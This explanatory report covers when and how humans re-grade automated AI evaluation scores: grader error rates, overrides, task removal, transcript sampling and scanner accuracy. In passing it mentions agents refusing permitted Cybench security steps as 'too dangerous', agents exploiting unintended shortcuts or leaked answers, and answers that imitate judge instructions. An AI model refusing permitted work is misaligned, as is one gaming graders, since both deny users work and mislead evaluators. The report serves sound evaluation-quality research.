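# Manual adjustment of automated evaluation scores: when human re-grading is justified and how it affects reproducibility

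## How automated grading works and what it means to change a score by hand

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Evaluators usually have a program or a second model do the marking, because human graders are slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines automated evaluation in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as scoring without direct human judgement of each item. Automatic graders make mistakes, so evaluators also read some answers themselves and change the grades they think are wrong. The effect can be large. In December 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that one agent's score rose from 78% to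 95% after the team re-graded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth.

### From one answer to a score

UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, includes an example evaluation with one task. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer key is "Paris". Inspect sends the question to the model, stores the reply, and gives the reply and the key to an automatic grader, which checks whether the reply ends with the key. A reply that does, such as "The capital is Paris", scores 1, and any other reply scores 0. With more tasks, the overall score is the average of these ones and zeros. As UK AISI's *Log Files* describes, the log file keeps the question, reply, key and grade for every task. Nobody could re-grade the replies later without this record.

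An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools provided by a surrounding program called the scaffold, so it leaves a longer record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state the attempt leaves behind. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

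The rules for which answers count affect the score before anyone overrides a grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: one right, one wrong, one on which the grading code crashed, and one for which a grading model returned no readable verdict. Inspect leaves the last two out of the total and reports an accuracy of 50%. Counting all four would give 25%. If the tested model replies in the wrong format, however, its answer stays in the total and counts as wrong.

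### Two ways for a grade to be wrong

A false fail is a correct answer that the grader marked wrong. A false pass is an answer that the grader marked right and that should not count. Here is an invented run of 100 answers:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks pass | 50 | 4 (false passes) | 54 |
| Grader marks fail | 10 (false fails) | 36 | 46 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

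The raw score is 54% and the true score is 60%. The grader made 14 mistakes, but the score is off by only six points because the false passes cancel some of the false fails.

Error rates are easy to misread, since the same ten false fails give two quite different percentages. They are 17% of the 60 correct answers, which is the false-fail rate. They are also 22% of the 46 fails, and that is the figure a reviewer meets when reading through a pile of failures. The false-pass rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grader errors in model training, give the relation between the two rates and the score. If p is the false-pass rate and f the false-fail rate, then on average

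raw score = p + (1 − p − f) × true score.

With the numbers above, 0.10 + 0.733 × 0.60 = 0.54. The factor of 0.733 also shrinks differences between models, so a model that is ten points better than another will look only about seven points better. This assumes that grading errors depend only on whether the answer is right, but in practice they often depend on other things too, such as the problem's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite one grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest.

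The columns of the table also depend on how someone defined "correct." A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false pass if the test is supposed to measure reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters. The definition affects failures too. In an example from Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, but the evaluation as written marked it a failure.

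### The main kinds of grader

The simplest graders match the answer against a key. They may require the whole reply to equal the key, look for the key anywhere in the reply, allow a numerical tolerance, or test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Their usual mistake is to reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…". *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this mistake is in mathematics. The researchers had a model answer more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 answers that put the result in the required place but that a widely used rule-based grader marked wrong. Two other models then judged those answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one. The most common causes were ordinary words mixed into an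 answer, formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of the answers marked wrong, so it corresponds to the 22% in the invented run, not the 17%. Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. A grader that searches for "Paris" anywhere will pass "not Paris". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns about such negations and about replies that list every possible answer.

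Automated graders check computer code by running unit tests, small programs that test whether the code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, uses such tests. The model is given a description of the problem but not the tests, and its change passes only if it fixes what was broken and breaks nothing else. Gupta and Joshi find that tests mostly err by accepting bad code, because no test covers the faulty part. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

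Tests can reject good code too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which engineers found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those audited. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% tells us little about the other 362. Still, it isn't safe to assume that tests are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's error depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

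Other graders ignore what the agent wrote and check the final state, such as a file, a web page or a database row. They can give an agent credit for a state it did nothing to bring about. τ-bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the records in the same state as one that properly refuses. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

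When answers can't be checked against a key or by a test, evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades according to written instructions. In Inspect, the judge receives the question, the answer and a criterion, reasons about them, and ends with a letter for correct or incorrect, which the software extracts. LLM judges tend to err towards accepting answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a judge marking answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based grader on the same problems had rates of zero and 10.4%. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Other judges are too strict, including a mathematics grading model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Using a panel of judges gives limited improvement because judges tend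 to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Four things that "adjusting a score" can mean

The narrowest adjustment is the override, in which a person replaces one grade. Inspect has a function for this, where the reviewer enters the new value, a name and a reason. The log keeps the original grade in a history, and the software recalculates the average. The override doesn't change the model's answer, the grader or any other grade.

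An evaluator can instead repair the grader and re-score, which means running the new version over all the stored answers. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes this for Inspect, which can add the new grades beside the old ones (the default) or overwrite them. Re-scoring takes little compute because the model does not run again. It can change grades on answers that nobody has read, from pass to fail as well as from fail to pass. Editing a matching rule may therefore change grades the evaluator did not expect to change, whereas a reviewer who overrides three grades by hand knows which three changed.

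The third option is to remove tasks, which changes the score's denominator. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-bench Airline and judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. In numbers of tasks, the average went from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25, because the agents had hardly ever completed the removed tasks on all five attempts. The correction is legitimate if those tasks really were faulty, but it does not mean that the agents had solved them.

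Overriding and removing can therefore give different scores for the same grading errors. Suppose a reviewer of the invented run finds three of the ten false fails. Overriding them gives 57 out of 100, or 57%, while removing the three tasks gives 54 out of 97, or 55.7%. Evaluators also sometimes drop tasks for purely practical reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, reports results on the 484 of the 500 tasks that the research group has validated on its own computers.

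Lastly, an evaluator can run the model again and collect new answers. This is necessary when the task description was ambiguous or a tool was missing, because re-grading the stored answer cannot show what the model would have done with a clear description or the missing tool. But a new run can change much more than the fault that prompted it, especially if the scaffold has changed in the meantime, as Epoch AI's did in February 2026. An evaluator can also rerun the model by accident. When a call to an LLM judge fails in Inspect, the setting that retries after errors can repeat the whole task, including the tested model's answer, so the judge ends up grading a different reply.

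### Three questions about a score

People often ask whether an adjusted score is "reliable", and that word covers at least three separate questions.

One is validity, which is whether the score measures the ability the evaluators set out to measure. Zhu and colleagues split this into two conditions. The grade has to match success at the task, and success at the task has to require the ability. An override can fix only a failure of the first condition. The second fails on τ-bench when the empty-response agent succeeds without knowing any ticketing rules.

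It also matters whether someone else can regrade the stored answers and get the same grades. A matching rule does this well, but only if the second evaluator uses the same version and settings. Gupta and Joshi report that two configurations of a single grading library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the key. LLM judges are less repeatable. Inspect's judges normally run with the model provider's default settings, which often include some randomness, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* warns that borderline grades can change from run to run. Inspect's standard instructions to the judge also contain a new random code each time, to defend against answers that try to imitate the instructions, so the judge's input changes too. When human re-grading is criticised as unrepeatable, the automatic grade it replaced may not have been repeatable either.

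A fresh run of the model may also give a different score, even with perfect grading, because the model's behavior and its surroundings can vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that answers vary even when evaluators set the model's randomness to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt, which will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

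Overriding a grade by hand can make a score more valid but harder to reproduce. Suppose a model answers ten questions about capital cities, and the strict grader described earlier passes only replies that end with the key. The model passes eight. One of the two failures is a real mistake, and the other is "Paris is the capital of France", which is correct but ends with the wrong word. A reviewer overrides that grade and reports 9 out of 10, the true number of correct answers. A second evaluator downloads the stored answers, runs the published grader, and gets 8. To get 9, the second evaluator has to know that a person changed a grade, find the reply, and agree with the change. Nobody will dispute the Paris override, but many real cases are less obvious.

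The reviewer could have changed the grader to accept the key anywhere in the reply. Anyone who re-scored the replies would then get 9, but the looser rule would also pass a wrong reply like "Not Paris but Lyon", which the strict grader fails. Neither fix determines the score on the next run. Under the strict grader, the model might score 9 without an override if it phrases every correct answer in a form the grader accepts, or 6 if it phrases three of them in a form the grader rejects. The override applied only to one stored reply, so someone would have to read the new ones.

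## Choosing which results to review

Reviewers can read every answer to a few hundred short questions, but not every step an agent took on a few hundred long tasks. They therefore look first for patterns in the scores that suggest a fault in the test. Then they choose transcripts to read by taking all the failures, drawing a random sample, or running a scanner (a program or language model that searches transcripts for a particular kind of problem). The suspicious patterns can also appear when the test is fine, so they don't justify changing a grade before someone reads the transcripts.

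### Tasks that every model fails

Anthropic advises that when a frontier model attempts a task many times, such as 100, and fails every time, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. A reviewer can conclude very little from five failures, because a model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Even a model with a 3% chance will fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

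Reviewing failures becomes more useful as models improve, because faulty tasks account for a larger share of them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, five of which are faulty and reject every answer. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails about 52 tasks in total, and about a tenth of those failures come from the faulty tasks. If it solves 95% of the sound tasks, it fails about ten, about half of them because the task is faulty.

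Still, some tasks are simply hard. In *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025), six agents had to get data from a US government broadband database. They succeeded 52% of the time on average when the task needed one file, and never when it needed several files or a basic analysis. More specific instructions made no significant difference, which is evidence against unclear wording as the cause of the failures. The agents date from 2025, so the result is little evidence of what current ones can do.

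A reference solution, a working answer that should pass all the graders, can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task. If it fails, the fault is in the test. If it passes, the task is solvable, but the grader may still reject other correct answers. For example, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, found a task that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A reference solution saved there would pass without revealing the problem.

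A low score can also have several causes at once. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after fixes to the tasks and grading and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. The re-grading described earlier accounts for 17 of those 53 points. Most of the rise probably came from the scaffold change, and re-grading could not have produced that gain.

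### Tasks that stronger models fail more often

When Kirgis and colleagues searched τ-bench Airline for faulty tasks, they began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern is suspicious because a better model should usually do at least as well on a fair task. Anthropic describes one way this pattern can arise, using a case from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR found that in some of its own tasks the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader only passed scores above it. Models that followed the instructions failed as a result, so they did worse than models that ignored them.

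Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a statistical check. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the test reveals about its ability. From this they derive that the chance of a model passing a question must have the form

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance rises with ability on every question, so passing any one question should go along with a higher total. Suppose five models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% overall. If only the top three pass a certain question, the correlation between passing it and the total score is +0.87. If only the bottom two pass it, the correlation is −0.87, and an expert should look at the question.

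The researchers tried this and two related statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. They found invalid questions faster with these statistics than with two simpler methods, but each statistic missed some. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Such flaws can greatly affect rankings. On GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after the questions were revised.

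The question may simply test a different skill from the rest. For example, a model can be better overall but worse at reading Thai. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) classifies both questions that test the wrong skill and questions with wrong answer keys as bad. An override can help only when the key is wrong, though a question that tests the wrong skill may be worth removing.

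Chance can also produce the pattern, especially with few models. If two of five models pass a question and passing is unrelated to ability, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two weakest. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) orders just six models at a time by their performance on a benchmark and flags questions with odd results, but only for further review. This check can't replace the previous one, because a question that every model fails has no correlation with ability.

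### Scores far from published ones

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large gaps. The provider may be serving a degraded version of the model, for instance because of heavy compression or a bug in the software that runs it. In that case the answers are worse but the grades are correct, so the evaluator has to run the model again.

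A gap may also reflect a legitimate difference in settings. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by up to 20%. Sometimes the published number is less trustworthy. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

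*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges that the agents attempted ten times each. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The grader had correctly marked these attempts as failures, but the score was a weaker measure of the agents' skill than it seemed. In a safety test, a refusal may even be the result the evaluator hopes for.

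### Tool and format errors

According to Kirgis and colleagues, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these errors are faults in the test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A text search for "command not found" or "permission denied" will find many such errors.

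But agents cause many errors themselves by typing a wrong command or calling the wrong tool, and they often recover. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting a problem separately in passes and in failures. If tool errors appear in 60% of failures and 55% of passes, they probably explain little. If they appear in 60% of failures and 5% of passes, the failures are worth reading closely. Even then, the errors may not be the cause, since harder tasks tend to need more tool calls, which create more chances for error.

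Format errors raise the same doubt. The test is at fault if the instructions didn't specify how many digits to give, but the failure may be fair if they did.

### Reading all the failures or a random sample

The invented run of 100 answers from the previous section had 46 fails, ten of them false, and 54 passes, four of them false. A reviewer who reads all 46 fails can find and correct all ten false fails but none of the false passes, so the corrections can only raise the score. A reviewer who reads 25 answers at random will meet two or three false fails and one false pass on average. Random sampling leaves most of the wrong grades in place, but it is better for deciding whether the grader can be trusted at all, because it gives a fair estimate of how often the grader errs in each direction.

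Dubois and colleagues suggest mixing random picks with deliberate ones. They recommend sampling both passes and failures, then looking at tasks the model should have solved, tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, and cases near the pass mark. For agents, they add runs that hit a length limit, cases where an agent solved harder tasks but failed easier ones, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them. Because the deliberate picks target likely faults, they should turn up more faults per hour than random ones, but the share of faults among them will overstate how common faults are in the whole test.

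### How many clean transcripts are enough

CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate how many transcripts a reviewer must read, without finding a single problem, to rule out a given problem rate. Suppose 5% of transcripts have a problem and the reviewer catches 80% of the problems in the transcripts they read. The chance of finding one in any given transcript is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of finding none in n transcripts is 0.96ⁿ. The reviewer wants that chance to be at most 5%, so

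n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05 × 0.8) = 73.4,

which rounds up to 74. A scanner that catches only half of the problems needs 119. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Share of problems caught | To rule out a 5% rate | To rule out a 2.5% rate | To rule out a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 149 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 239 | 598 |
| 25% | 239 | 478 | 1,197 |

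For the 2.5% rate, Mohl and colleagues give lower figures of 99 for a perfect reviewer and 199 for a scanner that catches half the problems, but those figures match a rate of 3%. All these numbers depend on a person checking every suspected problem, so that false alarms don't count.

A clean sample does not show that the whole test is free of problems. Even with a fault rate just under 5%, a test with 500 tasks could have up to 24 faulty results, which is enough to change a ranking. If all of these are among the failures, the fault rate among failures is higher than the rate for the whole test. The finding also applies only to the kind of problem the reviewer was looking for, and only to the model and scaffold that produced the transcripts, because a different model may phrase its answers differently or find a new shortcut.

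The calculation also depends on the share of problems the reviewer catches, which is usually a guess. A reviewer who believes the figure is 80% when it is really 25% will stop at 74 transcripts instead of 239, and will have about a 39% chance of finding nothing wrong even if 5% of the transcripts have a problem. The formula also treats every transcript as an independent draw. Five attempts at each of 15 tasks make 75 transcripts, but if the faults are in the tasks, the reviewer has a sample of only 15. If a test has only 50 tasks, checking them all is simpler.

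Once a reviewer finds a real problem, they need to estimate how common it is. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 200 transcripts are usually enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points if it is below 10%.

### Letting a scanner choose

Scanners can review far more transcripts than people can, but people need to check how much they miss. Mohl and colleagues tested this for four kinds of problem. They wrote instructions for each kind and gave them to two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated each transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear problem that affects the result). A rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. Five human graders first labelled 770 transcripts without any scanner output, and the researchers used these to develop the scanners. The final test used new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and three benchmarks not used in development: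 KernelBench (code for graphics chips), τ²-bench (customer service) and CVE-Bench (attacks on websites). The graders reviewed 742 test transcripts, some flagged and some not.

| Problem | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by at least one | Share of combined flags that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
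| Task open to guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Tool failure | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Unclear answer formats are a common source of false fails, but even together the scanners missed about four in ten of these problems, and seven in ten of their flags were false alarms. These figures are rough because the graders confirmed only 20 format problems in the transcripts they read. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of those 20, but it caught only an estimated 25% of all format problems. The estimate is lower because the graders read only a small share of the many unflagged transcripts, so each missed problem they found there represented many more in the transcripts they didn't read. If they had checked only flagged transcripts, they would not have known that the scanner missed any problems.

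The graders could also see the scanners' output during the final test, which may have biased their labels towards the scanners' verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters blind to that output. On the other hand, Mohl and colleagues did not try to get the best performance from the scanners, so a version tuned to one benchmark might do better.

Many false alarms came from missing context. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing packages as a tool failure, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified them as intended. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged ordinary messages from the simulated customer as leaked answers. The scanners also found real problems. Some CORE-Bench tasks never specified how many digits an answer should have, and one rejected "light blue" because the answer key was "blue".

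CAISI had similar problems and found that its reviewer models were more reliable when given the agent's pass/fail result and the intended solution. It recommends starting with scanners that flag too much, combining several models, and using the flags to decide what people read first. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI also says that several of its practices went into the guide by Dubois and colleagues.

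Two other results suggest that scanners can do well on a narrow question. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed τ-bench Airline runs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether the benchmark was at fault. The models identified 23 and 24 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty, but also flagged 12 and nine sound ones. Some of that success may be circular, because the researchers started their own checks from a list the models had helped produce. In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which missed many refusals. A language model given a written definition of refusal then matched the human labels almost perfectly. A scanner can usually recognize a refusal from what the agent writes or does, but it needs to know what the grader expected to detect an unclear format.

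A scanner is therefore most useful together with a random sample of what it did not flag. Suppose it flags 60 of 500 transcripts, and reviewers confirm problems in 20 of those. They then read 50 of the other 440 at random and find two more problems. That 4% rate suggests about 18 problems in the unflagged transcripts and about 38 in total. By this estimate, the scanner caught roughly half of the problems, and about 16 are still in transcripts that nobody has read. The estimate of 18 is based on only two cases, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 60.

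## Deciding whether a grade should be changed

A scanner or a random sample leaves the reviewer with a set of doubtful grades, and someone has to rule on each one. Reading the transcript can cloud that ruling, because a model that worked sensibly for an hour and then reported the wrong number looks as if it deserved to pass. Four questions keep the decision tied to the task:

1. Did the answer meet the task as written? The reviewer goes by the instructions the model received, not by what the task's author probably had in mind.
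2. Is the answer key right? The reviewer checks it against something other than the model's answer, such as a fresh run of the code.
3. Did the environment work? A missing file or a dead website can make a task impossible.
4. Would the same ruling apply to any model that gave this answer? If the reviewer can't state the ruling as a general rule, the grade should stay as it is.

If the answer met the task's requirements and the answer key is right, the grader made the mistake and the reviewer raises the grade. If the key is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and checks every model's answer against the corrected key. If the environment failed, the evaluator removes the task or runs it again. Whether to record a raised grade as an override or fix the grader is a separate choice.

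Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, use a similar procedure for CORE-Bench. For each transcript, they judge whether the agent reproduced the paper's results by a correct process and whether it computed the right final answer. They attribute a failure to the test only if the agent did both. If it did only one, they count the failure as the agent's error and leave the grade unchanged. They are less strict about passes, which stand even if the agent ran only the part of the code it needed. The difference makes some sense, since a correct process is evidence that an answer the grader rejected is correct.

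Anthropic also suggests checking whether two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on an answer, and whether a reader can tell what the agent got wrong when it fails. A reviewer who can't find the agent's mistake has reason to examine the task, but not yet to raise the grade.

### Grounds for changing a grade

A grader bug is the easiest reason to defend for changing a grade, because the reviewer needs no opinion about the subject. One CORE-Bench task has the answer "True". The answer key stored it as text, so the grader rejected agents that returned the logical value true, which a program stores differently. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes a more serious bug in ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The grader looks for the exact words "The answer is X.", but the models mostly put the letter in brackets, so the grader discards their answer and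 picks one at random. Accepting both forms raised a Llama model from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same stored answers, and from last place to fourth. If the grader still guesses when it can't read an answer, the score is about 80%, but roughly six points of that would be luck.

Models also give correct answers in words that differ from the key. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, used a grader that failed "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". Models answered each question from memory and again with the relevant policy clause in view, and in 168 of 3,042 cases a model was marked wrong both times. The researchers converted questions like these into lists of options, and in a later version the figure was 81 of 3,398. The fall doesn't prove that the models had known the answers, because the lists also made the questions easier by raising the chance of guessing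 right from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. Some answers were also plainly wrong. On one converted question, all 13 wrong answers given with the clause in view were "no exception applies", although the clause included the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances".

How closely an answer must match the reference is partly a matter of choice. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares three matching rules on the same answers to MATH-500. Relative to the main rule, the strictest lowered scores by 5.3 to 8.6 points, while the most lenient, which ignores degree signs and treats a/b as the same as a typeset fraction, raised them by 2.7 to 6.7 points. Notation alone separated the strict and lenient scores by at least eight points. An evaluator who decides on equivalence one answer at a time can move a score by a similar amount without noticing.

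Wrong answer keys are rarer, at least in CORE-Bench, where Nadgir and colleagues found one. The task asked for the highest value on a graph's vertical axis, but the key listed the lowest, so an agent could pass only by giving the wrong value. A key can also be incomplete. Another task asks for "the p-value" of a statistical comparison, but the paper's code produces three, and the researchers now accept any of them. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, graders should check the key, but the evidence for changing it should come from outside the models under test, because models often make the same mistakes.

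Ambiguous instructions call for more judgement. One CORE-Bench question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without specifying which one. An answer should pass if it is right on at least one sensible reading of the question, and fail if it is wrong on every reading. Mohl and colleagues describe a CVE-Bench task in which the agent had to send the contents of a stolen file in the form {'file_path': 'file_content'}. That could mean the literal word "file_path" or the file's actual path. One agent tried the literal word, reread the instruction, tried the actual path and passed. An agent that stopped after the first attempt would have failed despite having broken into the site. The human reviewer still gave the ambiguity only 1 on the scale from 0 to 3, which means that the evidence of a flaw was inconclusive.

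These faults can be common. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks (27.4%), and human reviewers identified 249 (34.1%). Two of the main faults can justify a higher score: tests that enforce details missing from the prompt, and prompts that omit requirements nobody could reasonably infer. A third main fault is tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, so a broken task does not always justify a higher score.

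If a task is impossible, for example because it depends on a dataset whose web address no longer works, removing it is justified. Changing its grade from fail to pass is not, because the agent never produced the result. Other impossible tasks are harder to spot. Before including one CORE-Bench task, the team ran its code three times and got the same answer each time. Several agents later failed the task without any apparent mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies. In another task, the answer depends on whether the agent uses Python 3.6, as the original paper did, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. In both tasks, an agent can run the code correctly and still get a number that differs from the answer key.

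### Failures that should stand

A grade should not be raised just because the agent came close. Nadgir and colleagues describe a task that asked for a particular accuracy figure from a drug-sensitivity study. GPT-5.4 computed all four of the study's figures and reported the wrong one. It had done most of the work, but choosing the right figure was part of the task. In another run, Opus 4.6 fixed a difficult software fault and computed the correct value, but hit the 45-minute time limit before submitting it. That run should not be upgraded either, because the limit applied to every agent using the same scaffold, and others ran out of time too. The limit was unfair relative to agents using the CORE-Agent scaffold, which had five hours, but the remedy is to run the agents again with equal limits. An upgrade would help only the agent whose transcript someone happened to read.

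An evaluator who thinks unfinished work deserves some credit can write a partial-credit rule and apply it to every model. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. For example, a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

When a task asks for a result, a wrong answer should also remain a failure even if the reasoning was sound. Under the rules Nadgir and colleagues use, an agent fails if it reproduces a paper correctly but makes a mistake in the final computation, or if it computes the right value but misreports it. In either case, anyone relying on the agent would receive a wrong number. Nadgir and colleagues' figures also suggest that most failures on a repaired test are not grading problems. Of 56 failures they classified on the corrected version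 of CORE-Bench, 18 came from using the wrong metric or computation, 17 from running out of time, and only three from precision, rounding or format.

The case for changing a grade is less simple when a model breaks a clearly stated format. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, the instructions specified the column names for an output file. Claude Opus 5 used its own labels on one task, and the grader treated the columns as missing. It also made format errors on two other tasks and ranked seventh, with a score of 0.406. The researchers let the failures stand because most other models had followed the instructions. They also reported that leaving out those three tasks for every model would put Opus 5 second with 0.455, just behind GPT 5.6 Sol with 0.458. The adjusted score is useful for judging the model's ability in biology, but it somewhat favors Opus 5 because the researchers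 chose the three tasks based on its errors alone.

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, takes the opposite approach. Small models and models with extra medical training often ignored the format instructions, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt asked for a concise answer. Its grader for multiple-choice questions accepts the letter, the full text of the option, or both. This is reasonable because the test measures medical knowledge, which a model can show by writing either "B" or the name of the disease. Column names matter more, because another program may have to read the file. An evaluator can forgive format errors, but the choice should follow from what the test measures and apply to every model. Forgiving them for one model after seeing its score changes the test for that model alone.

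### When the format rule was never stated

Reviewers disagree most about answers that break a rule the instructions never mentioned. CORE-Bench, for example, left the required number of digits unspecified and, in one task, rejected "light blue" because the answer key was "blue".

The case for raising a failing grade is that the model did everything the evaluator asked. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical tests, classifies a grading criterion as faulty if it imposes needlessly strict requirements that the prompt did not ask for. Anthropic likewise advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Grading on an unstated rule mostly measures whether the model guessed the evaluator's habits, and it can reward a model for having learned those habits from earlier versions of the test.

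The argument against leniency is that people follow unstated rules all the time, and a capable agent should infer some of them. A programmer who adds a function to an existing project is expected to name it like its neighbours. Someone asked for a number from a scientific program can safely report all the digits it printed, because a reader can round a long number but can't recover dropped digits. Leniency also makes answers easier to guess. Mohl and colleagues note that many CORE-Bench answers, such as colours and labels, already come from a small set, so accepting every shade of blue makes guessing easier still. And "light blue" is a wrong answer for the blue line if the graph also contains a light blue one.

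A reviewer should upgrade a failed answer only if the missing detail doesn't change what the answer claims. If the graph has a single blue line, "blue" and "light blue" identify the same line, and the reviewer should upgrade that answer for every model that gave it. If there are two blue lines, the failure should stand. Some cases will remain unclear, and the human reviewers in the study by Mohl and colleagues often had reasonable disagreements. If two experts who have seen only the instructions can't agree on an answer, the task is faulty, and it is more honest to remove it or report the score both ways than to let one reviewer decide.

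Writing the decision down as a rule shows which cases it covers. Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, the documentation for a version of the test that runs in Inspect, states that since December 2025 the grader has rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the key. If the key is 96.12, an answer of 96.124991 now passes. Nadgir and colleagues made a similar change for unrounded answers. But Anthropic's example of an unfair failure is the reverse. The answer is 96.12 and the key is 96.124991…, so rounding to the key's precision leaves the answer unchanged. Nadgir and colleagues also added a small tolerance, but its default setting allows a difference of only about 0.001 for a number of that size, and the difference here is 0.005. Based on these descriptions, the answer could still fail, although a person grading by hand would probably have accepted both answers.

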